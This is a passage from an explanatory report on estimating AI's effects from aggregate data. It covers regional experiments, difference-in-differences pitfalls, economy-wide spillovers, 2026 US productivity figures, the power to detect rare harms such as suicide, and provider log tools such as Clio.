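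Dew and colleagues show that this confusion is common in real marketing data. It is especially likely when spending changes gradually, and converting spending into a stock makes any series change more gradually. Google's *General product information* describes Meridian's remedy, which is to split a channel by hand into separate periods, each with its own effect. For AI, that might mean adding a channel for each major model release, and every channel would need its own parameters.

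Mobile Dev Memo's *Why media mix modeling fails* warns that a model will almost certainly attribute the effects of a new or fast-growing channel to larger, older ones. If a companion app spread quickly among teenagers and harmed them, the model could therefore attribute that harm to ChatGPT.

Long-lasting effects are harder to detect than the formula for delay suggests. Jin and colleagues assume that the effect of advertising wears off within 13 weeks. If the effect of AI on a student's skills has a half-life of a year, α is 0.5^(1/52) ≈ 0.987 a week, and steady use builds up a stock worth about 76 weeks of use. A service outage that stopped all use for a week would lower that stock by only 1.3%. Outages and holidays could reveal effects that fade within days, but hardly any that build up over years.

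Outcome data are also scarcer than sales data, because shops count sales every week while schools may hold an important exam only once a year. Fifty regions with three years of annual results give 150 observations, about as many as in the national advertising datasets that Chan and Perry consider too small. The approach is more promising for outcomes that hospitals, employers or helplines record weekly in many regions.

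Before collecting any outcome data, a researcher could check whether the model can separate the effects of different products. The researcher would take regional usage totals for each product, remove average differences between regions and between weeks, and calculate how closely the remaining changes in use are correlated. If two products still have a correlation of 0.95, only their combined effect is worth estimating. If they vary separately, the researcher could follow Chen and Lim's advice to fit several plausible models and report the range of results, and could use regional experiments to rule out models that get the effects wrong.

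## Regional experiments, and how other methods fare against them

A regional experiment randomly assigns whole areas to get an AI system or go without it, then compares the areas' totals, so nobody has to look at what any one person did. Because the assignment is random, the two groups of areas initially differ only by chance, and an analyst can calculate how large chance differences are likely to be. This removes the need to argue that the comparison is fair, as a study comparing programmers' jobs with cleaners' jobs must.

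Advertisers run these trials partly because they can't see individual data. *Advertising Incrementality Measurement Using Controlled Geo-Experiments* (2020) explains that closed ad networks often keep records of individual users to themselves, so advertisers can rarely randomise users. Researchers outside an AI company usually can't see user records or randomise users either.

### The advertisers' design

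Two Google researchers set out the usual design in 2011 (Vaver and Koehler, in *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments*). The advertiser divides a country into areas where it can both target ads and count sales. In the United States these are often the 210 media markets defined by the ratings company Nielsen. Postal codes are usually too small, because location targeting makes mistakes and people shop outside their own neighbourhood. During a "pretest" period, every area gets the same advertising. The advertiser then changes its spending in a randomly chosen group of areas and fits the regression

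sales in test period = β₀ + β₁ × sales in pretest period + β₂ × extra spending + error

The first two terms capture the season and anything else that affects all areas, and β₂ is the extra sales per added dollar of ads. Suppose sales rise from 100 to 110 in areas where ad spending stayed the same, and from 100 to 116 in similar areas with $2 of extra ads. The season accounts for 10 of the 16 added sales, and the ads for the other 6, or 3 per dollar.

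In one of these experiments, an advertiser showed its search ads in half the areas for several weeks. Each extra click cost $3, while Google's billing records showed a price of $2.40 per click. The two figures are consistent if 80% of the paid clicks were extra (2.40 ÷ 3) and the other 20% came from people who would otherwise have clicked on a free link to the same site.

In one example, the extra clicks stopped the day the ads ended. In another, shop sales stayed higher for some time after ad spending returned to normal, so the advertiser had to keep tracking sales. A trial of a tutoring chatbot would likewise have to continue until the exams.

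The design's regression on extra spending does not carry over to AI, because nobody sets how much the residents of an area use a chatbot. A regression on hours of use would partly compare areas where people chose to use the chatbot a lot with areas where they didn't, which would lose the benefit of randomising. It is safer to compare all the areas that received the chatbot with all those that didn't, which gives the access effect.

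### How many regions an experiment needs

The number of regions depends on how small an effect the experiment has to detect and how much regions fluctuate for other reasons. With equal groups, the usual approximation is

total regions = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ effect)²

The spread is the standard deviation of regional changes when nobody introduces anything. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the experiment would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. If regional changes have a spread of 5% and the effect is 2%, the experiment needs 4 × 7.84 × 6.25 = 196 regions, 98 in each group, so the 210 American media markets would be just enough.

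The population of the regions does not appear in the formula. Larger regions help only if their totals fluctuate less.

When AI is already widespread, the effect on a region is much smaller than the effect on a user. The table assumes that AI changes an outcome by 5% for each user and has no effect on anyone else.

| Difference in use between the groups | Effect on the regional total | Regions needed |
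|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 5% | 32 |
| 40 points | 2% | 196 |
| 20 points | 1% | 784 |
| 10 points | 0.5% | 3,136 |

Halving the difference in AI use between treatment and control regions quadruples the number of regions a trial needs. A trial that would have been easy before 2022, when few people used chatbots, may now need more regions than most countries have.

Better design recovers some of the lost precision. Vaver and Koehler rank areas by size, divide the list into small groups and randomly choose the area to treat in each group. This narrows the confidence interval by about 10%, the same gain as having 23% more regions (1 ÷ 0.9² = 1.23). They also use past data to predict an experiment's precision, so they don't have to guess the spread. They split the data into imaginary pretest and test periods, assign areas at random many times, and calculate how precise the result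 would have been. In the experiment on clicks, this predicted the real margin of error well, except at the very start of the test and once the imagined experiment was so long that they had to reuse past data.

Kerman, Wang and Vaver (2017) point out in *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework* that small countries may have too few areas for the method. Testing several things at once also uses up areas quickly. Google's *Measuring effectiveness* gives the example of an advertiser with ten regions that wants to compare two lengths of video, two messages and two kinds of targeting, which takes twelve groups of regions, including control groups. The same guide describes a trial of cat food ads that was spoiled because customers in the test regions had already stocked up during an earlier promotion. One promotion can decide the result when there are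 only ten areas, whereas unrelated local promotions would fall about equally on both groups with 200 randomly assigned areas.

### When researchers threw away the control group

Experiments can also be used to test other methods. A researcher takes a completed trial, discards the randomly chosen control group, estimates the effect by another method, and checks whether the estimate matches the trial's result.

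LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, did this with an American programme that gave up to twelve months of job training to people with very poor prospects. Imbens and Xu (2025) recount the results in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. In the experiment, training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control group with several comparison groups drawn from national surveys and tried seven regression methods, including two versions of difference-in-differences. The estimates varied widely, and many wrongly implied that training had greatly reduced earnings. Before the programme, men in the two main comparison groups had earned an average of about $14,000 and $19,000, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. Testing how well each model fitted the data did little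 to show which one to choose, a problem Chan and Perry later found in media mix models.

Methods have improved since then. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental answer for some of the same men by discarding survey respondents who did not resemble the trainees. Imbens and Xu find that various modern methods give similar estimates once the two groups have similar recorded characteristics. But when they applied such methods to earnings from before the training, which the training could not have affected, the results generally still showed an effect. The methods agree because they make similar comparisons, so their agreement is weak evidence that those comparisons are fair.

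Researchers had far more trials to work with in advertising. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, used 15 experiments in which Facebook had withheld a campaign's ads from randomly chosen users. They left those users out and compared people who saw the ads with similar people who were eligible but didn't see them. In half of the experiments, every method they tried misjudged the increase in purchases by a factor of three, usually overestimating it.

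A larger study, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), covered 663 experiments and used over 5,000 facts about each user. The table gives each method's median estimate of the increase due to the ads.

| Outcome | Experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching by probability of seeing the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
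| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's median estimate for purchases was nearly five times too high. Facebook's software shows ads to people it expects to respond, so many of those who saw an ad would have bought the product anyway. The researchers blame the data more than the models, because Facebook doesn't keep a full record of the information its software used to choose who saw each ad.

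### What these tests mean for group data

LaLonde and both Facebook studies used records of individuals. The errors they measured come from comparing people who received a treatment with people who did not, and the closest equivalent for AI is comparing users with non-users. Comparing regions avoids that problem because a region's enthusiasts and refusers count towards the same total, though it still requires parallel trends, meaning that the regions would have changed by the same amount without the difference in AI use. The errors found at Facebook are therefore a poor guide to how far off a comparison between Italy and France might be.

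A test at the online marketplace eBay is closer, because the benchmark was a regional experiment. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) studied the company's search advertising using random assignment across the 210 media markets. According to Gordon and colleagues, estimates made without an experiment could have led to very poor spending decisions. The eBay researchers analysed their experiment with difference-in-differences, the method used for Change.org and Italy. The method was more trustworthy at eBay because the markets were chosen at random, which gave a good reason to expect parallel trends.

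### Invented laws and false positives

Researchers can also test a method for analysing group data without a trial, by using it to estimate the effect of an event that never happened. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) used 21 years of data on women's wages in the 50 American states. They picked 25 states and a starting year at random, pretended those states had passed a law, and estimated its effect on wages. They repeated this hundreds of times. A sound method should find a "significant" effect about 5% of the time, but the standard regression found one in up to 45% of cases. The false effects were typically around 2%, large enough to look important.

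The false positives arise because a state with unusually high wages one year tends to have them the next year too. The regression treats 21 years of data as 21 independent observations, though they provide much less evidence than that. When the researchers made the invented law switch on and off at random dates, the false positive rate fell to 5%. In simulations based on the same 50 states, the rate also fell when the period was shorter.

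| Years of data | Invented law appears significant | Real 2% effect detected |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 49% | 66% |
| 11 | 20% | 64% |
| 7 | 15% | 64% |
| 5 | 8% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 28% |

With 21 years of data, the test gives a false alarm half the time when there is no effect, so its result in the last column, though the best, is of little use. With two years of data, the false alarm rate is acceptable, but the test misses a real 2% effect almost three times out of four. This agrees with the formula for regional experiments, which gives about a 29% chance of detecting such an effect with 50 regions and a spread of 5%.

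Researchers with long series can average them into one figure before the event and one after. Bertrand and colleagues found that this works even with about ten states, if the analyst allows for the small number. Clustering the standard errors by state also works well with 50 states. These precautions matter even more for AI studies that use weekly figures. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.95, two years of weekly data provide about as much information about a region's average as three independent weeks.

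*How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* predates most of the newer methods. Coglianese and Fang (2026) tested 13 methods in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, running more than 134,000 similar tests on monthly data from 1990 to 2024. In each test, they pretended something had happened in a single state and measured its "effect" over the following year. The table compares the average squared error of three methods with that of ordinary difference-in-differences. Negative numbers mean a smaller error.

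| Outcome | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | −16% | −20% | −29% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | −10% | −11% | −28% |
| Employment growth, household-based estimates | +8% | +8% | +27% |
| Employment growth, employers' records | −4% | −8% | −35% |
| House price growth | −60% | +25% | +52% |

Matrix completion, which estimates the counterfactual from patterns across all states and months, was the best of the 13 methods for three outcomes and worse than difference-in-differences for the other two. Another relative of synthetic control did worse on all five outcomes, with over 100 times the squared error on one. Methods that fit past data flexibly can find a better comparison, but they can also fit noise. Coglianese and Fang advise researchers to run placebo tests on their own data before choosing a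 method.

The choice of state mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Errors were smaller for large, varied states such as Texas, Pennsylvania and Ohio than for unusual ones such as Nevada, Alaska and Hawaii, which are hard to match using data from other states. A government running a pilot in one state should therefore avoid the unusual ones.

Even in a typical state, we can learn little about unemployment from a single pilot. Ordinary difference-in-differences had an average squared error of 1.56, or a typical error of about 1.25 percentage points. If one state banned chatbots and its unemployment rate changed by a percentage point as a result, nobody could distinguish that change from ordinary fluctuations.

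Real studies of AI probably have larger errors than these placebo tests show. The tests assign invented events at random, so they measure only how much the estimates scatter. Companies and regulators choose where to launch or ban a product, and any link between that choice and local trends adds a bias that these tests don't measure.

### Staging a release so that its effects are measurable

Companies and governments already release many AI tools in stages, because they want to find faults early or cannot train all their staff at once. Releasing a tool area by area in random order would turn the release into a regional experiment. Change.org's launch happened to be staggered like such an experiment, but it covered only four countries and their order was not randomized.

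Suppose an education ministry is buying a tutoring chatbot for 200 school districts. It can add 50 districts each term, and it draws the order by lot. If the outcome is a total that districts already report every term, with a spread of 5%, the ministry could detect the following effects with 80% power.

| Term | Districts with the chatbot | Districts still waiting | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
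| 1 | 50 | 150 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | None |

By the fourth term there is no comparison group, so the ministry can't measure effects that take more than three terms to appear. Combining the terms would help less than if they were independent, because a district that does unusually well in one term tends to do so in the next. The ministry should also avoid comparing new starters with districts that have had the chatbot for a year, for the reason Goodman-Bacon gave.

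Most of the work comes before the launch. The ministry has to choose the outcome and publish its plan. It can use past figures, as Vaver and Koehler did, to check whether 200 districts are enough. It should group districts by size and past results before drawing lots. During the release, it needs only the total use in each district from the provider, including districts still waiting. A district can negotiate for that number without asking to see any conversations.

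The rollout order should be random even among volunteers, because schools may ask for a tutoring tool after a bad year. Suppose a school's average falls from 70 to 64, the school adopts a chatbot, and the average returns to 70, as it would have done anyway. A difference-in-differences estimate will include those 6 points in the chatbot's effect. Economists know this pattern from job training, where people tend to enrol just after their earnings have dropped. Drawing lots among the schools that applied removes the problem, because those still waiting had bad years too.

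A provider that wants to keep measuring after the launch could rotate a feature among areas. Vaver and Koehler proposed this for ads in *Periodic Measurement of Advertising Effectiveness Using Multiple-Test-Period Geo Experiments* (2012), with each area moving between the test and control groups over several periods. Rotation suits features whose effects fade quickly, such as a reminder to take a break from a companion app. It would not work for a tutor, because the tutor's effect on what students know lasts after their area moves to the control group.

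### Delay, fairness, rival products and consent

Random staging makes some areas wait a few months for the tool, which deprives people there of any benefit and spares them any harm. The delay matters little when the provider could not have served everyone at once anyway. A company that could launch everywhere tomorrow gives up more by waiting, and may offer to delay the launch in only a few areas, which makes the experiment much less precise. Detecting a 2% effect takes 196 regions when half of them wait, but 544 when only a tenth do.

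A lottery can also seem unfair to the areas that lose. When nobody knows who would benefit most, a lottery is arguably fairer than giving the tool first to the districts with the best-connected officials. If some areas clearly need the tool more, the government can serve them first and draw lots among the rest, though the results will then apply only to the areas in the lottery.

Rival products are the hardest practical problem. Many students in districts still waiting for the official tutor already have free chatbots on their phones, so the experiment measures only what the tutor adds to those. That is the right figure for deciding whether to buy the tutor. The difference in AI use between districts with and without it may also be only 10 or 20 percentage points, in which case the trial would need hundreds or thousands of districts. New kinds of product are easier to study than chatbots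 in general, if the experiment starts before competitors copy them.

Using only totals protects privacy, but people in the treated areas have not consented to the experiment, and most will not know about it. Defenders can reply that companies change their products all the time without asking, and that launching everywhere at once exposes more people while giving researchers less to learn from. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that because field experiments directly affect people, researchers have a duty to design them so that society learns as much as possible. By that standard, a trial with too few regions to detect the effect being studied is hard to justify.

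The reply is convincing for a homework tool that a school board has approved in public, with a way for families to opt out. It is much weaker for a product that researchers suspect of causing serious harm, such as a companion app that may worsen depression in teenagers. Sending such an app to randomly chosen towns would be wrong even if the company planned to release it everywhere later. The company could instead randomise the order in which towns receive a protective feature, such as a time limit, and compare the towns' totals. That would measure how much the feature helps without exposing anyone to a risk they did not already face.

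## Economy-wide effects, spillovers and rare harms

Even a perfectly randomised regional experiment measures only the difference between areas with an AI system and areas without it. If the system also affects the areas without it, the comparison misses that part of its effect. This omission is minor for a tool that drafts petitions but serious for effects on jobs, wages and prices, because workers and companies in both groups of areas compete in the same markets.

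### The missing intercept

The regressions for Change.org, Stack Overflow and the American payrolls all include a level for each period, which also absorbs any effect of AI that all groups share. Suppose AI changes outcomes everywhere by δ, and by a further β for each unit of exposure. After the release,

outcome = group level + (period level + δ) + β × exposure + error

The regression estimates the sum in brackets as a single number, so an analyst cannot separate δ from the effect of a recession that hit everyone in the same months. The effect on the whole economy is δ + β × average exposure, but the regression isolates only β. Economists call δ the missing intercept. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) reports that research comparing groups often has this problem.

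Consider two occupations that start with 100 workers each. The table shows four things AI might do to them.

| | Exposed occupation | Unexposed occupation | Measured gap | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five workers move from one to the other | 95 | 105 | −9.5% | 200 |
| Five exposed jobs disappear | 95 | 100 | −5% | 195 |
| AI destroys jobs in both | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| AI creates jobs in both | 110 | 110 | 0 | 220 |

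In the first row the gap is 9.5%, because 95 ÷ 105 = 0.905, but total employment has not changed. Each person who moves counts twice, once as a loss to the exposed occupation and once as a gain to the comparison group. In the second row five people are out of work, but the gap is about half as large. In the last two rows employment changes by 20 jobs and the gap is zero. The 19% employment gap among young Americans is therefore consistent with a large loss of jobs, a small one or none.

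Unemployment figures are a real example of a gap near zero. *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of American occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The brief interprets this as a general weakening of the job market rather than AI destroying jobs. That is probably right, but the two figures alone don't establish it. Unemployment would also rise in both groups if office workers who lost their jobs to AI took warehouse jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people.

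With wages, the same movement of workers makes the gap too small instead of too large. Suppose pay in exposed jobs falls by 5%, and the people who leave them push pay in unexposed jobs down by 2%. The gap is then about 3%, which understates the loss in exposed jobs and does not show the loss in unexposed ones. The economists Robert Minton and Casey Mulligan have studied this kind of spillover. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Truth on the Market, 2025) explains their point that prices carry a shock from one part of a market to the rest, so the control group is seldom unaffected.

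Companies can also gain at each other's expense. In a 2026 working paper summarised by the think tank ITIF, Tania Babina and colleagues compared firms by how quickly AI specialists grew as a share of their staff. Firms where this share grew one standard deviation faster saw sales per worker grow by an extra 6.2 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. If some of the extra sales came from rivals, the national gain is smaller than the difference between the firms.

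### Ways to recover the total

One remedy is to compare larger units, such as whole cities. Someone who leaves a clerical job for a sales job in the same city changes the totals for both occupations but not the city's total. Comparing cities therefore removes the double counting in the first row of the table, though people still move between cities and companies still sell to customers elsewhere.

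Larger units also differ less in their exposure to AI. Scores vary widely between occupations, but every city has a mixture of jobs. A research review by the think tank Brookings notes that clerical work, for instance, is not especially concentrated in particular places. Suppose AI lowers employment by 10% in an occupation with a score of 1, and proportionally less in occupations with lower scores. The effects on employment in two cities with average scores of 0.35 and 0.40 would then differ by only 0.5 percentage points, which ordinary local events could easily hide.

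Even a clean comparison of cities gives only a relative effect. In 2013, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labour markets with more and less competition from Chinese imports. They multiplied the regional estimate by national import growth and concluded that imports explained a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs. This calculation assumes that imports had no effect common to all regions, for example through interest rates or the price of materials. Anyone who multiplies a regional AI estimate by national AI use makes the same assumption.

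Some economists estimate the missing intercept from other evidence. Wolf (2023), in *The Missing Intercept*, works out when a change in private spending affects the economy in the same way as an equal change in government spending. Under those conditions, researchers can estimate the missing intercept from the long record of how economies respond to government budgets. For the American tax rebates of 2008, that record suggests it was close to zero. The method might suit the construction of data centres, which is a change in spending, but not chatbots that do a clerk's work, because they change how much a company can produce with a given staff, which extra government spending doesn't do.

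Matthes and colleagues instead estimate the relative and common effects together by combining differences between groups with changes over time. Their examples are government spending and gains on shares, both of which rise and fall repeatedly. Even so, their estimates of the total effect are precise only with some prior information. AI use has risen once and has not fallen back, so its common effect would be even harder to estimate.

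The most complete remedy is a model of the whole economy, with equations for how households, companies and the central bank respond to one another. It estimates the total effect directly, but the estimate depends on every equation in the model.

### US output in 2026

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman used such a model to estimate how much building data centres has added to American output. The model comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and has 284 equations, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data.

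By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP). Furman assumed that 75% of this paid for imports. Imported chips are counted as investment and then subtracted as imports, so they add nothing to GDP. That leaves 1.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.33% of GDP spent on American goods and labour. In the full model, GDP is 0.3% higher than it would have been, so the other responses nearly cancel out. For instance, people employed by the boom spend more, but higher interest rates reduce housebuilding. Including the extra spending by shareholders when share prices rise brings the total to 0.6%.

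Furman calls this the result of "just one model", and it depends considerably on the assumed import share. Trade data suggest that the share could be above 75%. At 85%, direct domestic spending would be about 0.2% of GDP instead of 0.33%. The estimate also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which are what most people mean by its economic effect.

A year earlier, Furman had published a figure that seems to contradict this one. He calculated that information-processing equipment and software were 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). The 92% is an accounting share, so it doesn't measure how much slower growth would have been without the boom. Furman said at the time that without it, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, perhaps making up about half of the lost growth. Carpinelli, Natoli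 and Taboga (2026) found that AI-related investment contributed much less to growth in 2025 than to demand, because so much of the equipment was imported.

Total output shows little sign of anything unusual. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) reports that GDP grew by 2.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, in line with the 2% that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco considers normal.

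### Why one national series cannot identify the cause

If AI helps people work faster, it should raise labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is equivalent to a rise of about 0.9% in three months. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

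Longer averages show a clearer change. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) puts productivity growth at 2.5% a year since the start of 2023, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004. Productivity has therefore grown about one point a year faster since ChatGPT arrived than in the preceding period. But International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), citing the same bank's research, reports that investment and heavier use of staff and equipment contributed 1.3 points of the recent 2.5, nearly twice as much as before. That increase accounts for roughly 0.6 of the extra point. AI could have caused some of the 0.6, since data centres count as investment, and all, some or none of the remaining 0.4.

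The starting date also affects the result. Measured productivity jumped early in the pandemic and later fell back. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, thinks this was mostly an artefact of who was working and how intensively companies used their staff and equipment. When restaurants close, for example, waiters stop working. They produce less per hour than lawyers, so average output per hour rises even though nobody has become more productive. If such distortions made the early 2023 figure 1% too low, growth since then would be overstated by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

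冯 (2026) interviewed two economists for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, and they drew different conclusions from the American data. Furman measured growth of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total over that period. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD looked at what remains after accounting for equipment and labour. He found no AI contribution in 2024 or 2025, and a fall in 2026.

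Federal Reserve staff take a view closer to Mihov's. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the faster growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

A small effect on the total could still be worth a lot of money. In a household survey that SIEPR cites, over 40% of employed people used AI at work. If AI raised their output by 3%, national productivity would be 1.2% higher, worth roughly $400 billion a year. Spread over three and a half years, that gain would add about 0.35 percentage points to annual growth. Average growth has differed by one or two points between periods for other reasons, so nobody could recognise an effect of 0.35 points from the national series.

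Comparing industries provides more data, but it brings back the missing intercept. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) uses broader groups of industries, with high, medium and low exposure to AI. The highly exposed group grows fastest, but the trends in all three have been fairly steady, with no clear break that AI would explain.

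Official accounts also don't list AI separately, so researchers have to decide when each industry began to use it. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, based on figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the results are less robust under a different choice of when AI became widespread. If a hospital uses AI to treat patients better at the same cost, output figures based on revenue may not change.

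### Detecting a 1% change in suicides

Rare harms raise a different problem, because even complete national records contain too few cases. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. If chatbots changed that number by 1%, the difference of 490 deaths would matter enormously to the families affected, but it might not be detectable in the national figures.

The count would vary from year to year even if nothing about the country changed. For independent rare events, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, which is about 221 for 49,000 deaths. An effect of 490 deaths is 2.2 times the standard deviation, so an analyst who knew exactly how many deaths to expect without chatbots would detect it about 60% of the time.

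Nobody knows that number. If an analyst uses last year's count instead, both counts vary by chance, which raises the standard deviation to 221 × √2 ≈ 313 and lowers the probability of detection to 35%. The underlying rate also drifts. The count rose from about 46,000 in 2020 to 48,200 in 2021 and 49,500 in 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period. If drift has a standard deviation of 1,000 deaths a year, the total standard deviation is √(313² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,048, and the probability of detection falls to 8%, only slightly above the test's 5% false alarm rate.

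Comparing regions removes any drift they share, but it splits the deaths into smaller groups and measures only the effect of the difference in AI use between regions. Comparing age groups helps if the effect is concentrated in one of them. Every row of the table assumes 490 extra deaths. The rows on age assume that all of these are among people under 25, who account for 6,500 of the 49,000 deaths.

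| Comparison, one year with the next | Difference to detect | Standard deviation | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total, no drift | 1% | 0.6% | 35% |
| National total, with drift | 1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Half the states use chatbots, half don't | 2% | 1.3% | 35% |
| 60% of people use them in half the states, 40% in the rest | 0.4% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Under-25s and older people, shared drift | 7.5% | 1.9% | 98% |
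| Under-25s and older people, separate drift of 3% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 57% |

Under the ideal conditions in the third row, comparing regions brings the probability back up from 8% to 35%, because the shared drift cancels out. In the more realistic fourth row, the regional comparison has a probability of 6%, no better than the national total. Averaging five years before and five years after would raise this only to 11%, even if the states' trends stayed parallel for the whole decade.

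Comparing age groups is far more useful, but only if most of the harm falls on the young. If the 490 deaths were spread evenly, deaths in both age groups would rise by 1% and the difference between the increases would be zero, as in the last two rows of the table on jobs. A gap between the age groups could also have other causes. For example, the national crisis line 988 opened in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and young people may use it more or less than their parents do. An analyst would want to check whether the gap grew faster where teenagers took up chatbots faster, but that check has the same weakness as other regional comparisons.

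### Symptoms, fraud and votes

Surveys of symptoms need far fewer people than counts of deaths. If answers were independent, about 2,200 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.085 standard deviations, the size Braghieri and colleagues found for Facebook. By the same formula, detecting a 1% change in suicides requires about 1.1 billion person-years in each group. Collecting that much data in the United States would take over six years if half the population used no chatbots. Students at the same college share many experiences, so their answers are not independent and a real survey would need more than 2,200 people per group, but it would still be feasible. However, average symptoms can rise without a rise in deaths, and a few severe cases hardly change an average.

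Fraud is common enough to measure, but official totals depend on how many victims report it. If 5% of victims report a scam one year and 5.5% the next, recorded fraud rises by 10% even if the amount of fraud stays the same. News about AI voice cloning could raise the reporting rate by making victims realise they had been deceived. AI could also lower it by making scams so convincing that some victims never find out. Comparing places removes these effects only if reporting rates changed in the same way in all of them.

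Officials count votes almost exactly, but a general election comes only once every few years. In 2020, the winning margin in Georgia's presidential vote was a quarter of a percentage point. Suppose AI-written propaganda reached a random half of all counties and shifted the result there by that amount. If counties' swings from one election to the next have a standard deviation of 3 points, the formula for regional experiments shows that detecting the shift would take 4 × 7.84 × (3 ÷ 0.25)² ≈ 4,500 counties. The United States has about 3,100. Propaganda can therefore change who wins and still have too small an effect to detect in the results. Real campaigns also choose their targets, which makes the comparison harder.

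### What a null result rules out

When a study finds no significant effect, its interval shows how large an effect could still be there. Suppose the yearly comparison of suicides, with drift included, gave an estimate of zero. The 95% interval would run from about 2,050 fewer deaths to 2,050 more. That result would not justify a headline saying that chatbots have no effect on suicide, because the study could not distinguish zero effect from a thousand deaths in either direction. The Danish study of chatbots at work also found no significant effect, but its interval ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 2%.

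Small trials can give false reassurance about rare harms. If none of a trial's n participants suffers a serious harm, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that risk the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, is close to 5%. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases is therefore compatible with a risk of about one in 1,000, which would be 1.2 million people among OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users.

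As with exam scores, an average effect of zero can result from harm and benefit cancelling out. If chatbots prevented 500 suicides a year and caused 500 others, even a perfect estimate of the national total would show neither effect. Results for separate age groups or regions could reveal them only if they occurred in different groups.

A finding of no effect also applies only to the period studied. Soto and colleagues point out that past technologies raised measured productivity years after companies began investing in them, so the lack of a clear national effect by 2026 is weak evidence about the effect in 2030. SIEPR adds that productivity can fall at first, while companies divert staff to reorganising their work.

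Researchers can make a null result more useful by deciding in advance how large an effect would matter. A health ministry might decide to act on a 2% rise in teenage suicides. If the whole confidence interval lies below 2%, the study has ruled out a rise that large. If the interval runs from −5% to +6%, the study can't show whether such a rise happened, and the ministry should not treat the result as a reason to stop looking.

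## Provider logs compared with aggregate estimates

National death records are too coarse to reveal a small change in suicides, but a provider can search its conversations for people who say they are planning suicide. OpenAI did this in October 2025 and estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users, a number nobody could have estimated from group totals. But the estimate does not show how many of these people ChatGPT helped or harmed, because OpenAI did not know what they would have done without it.

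False alarms can also distort an estimate this small. If the true share were 0.05% and the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, OpenAI would still have estimated 0.15%.

### How Clio summarises conversations

With Anthropic's Clio system, a provider can study its logs without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An analyst starts with a question, such as what task the user wants done. Claude answers it for every conversation in a sentence or so, leaving out names and other private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers.

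Clio then discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a separate check removes any description that still contains private information. Researchers at Anthropic see only the groups and their sizes. In a demonstration with public data, Clio grouped a request for a caption to promote a marketing video under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

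To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On artificial conversations about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. Most errors were summaries that left out some of the topics in a long conversation.

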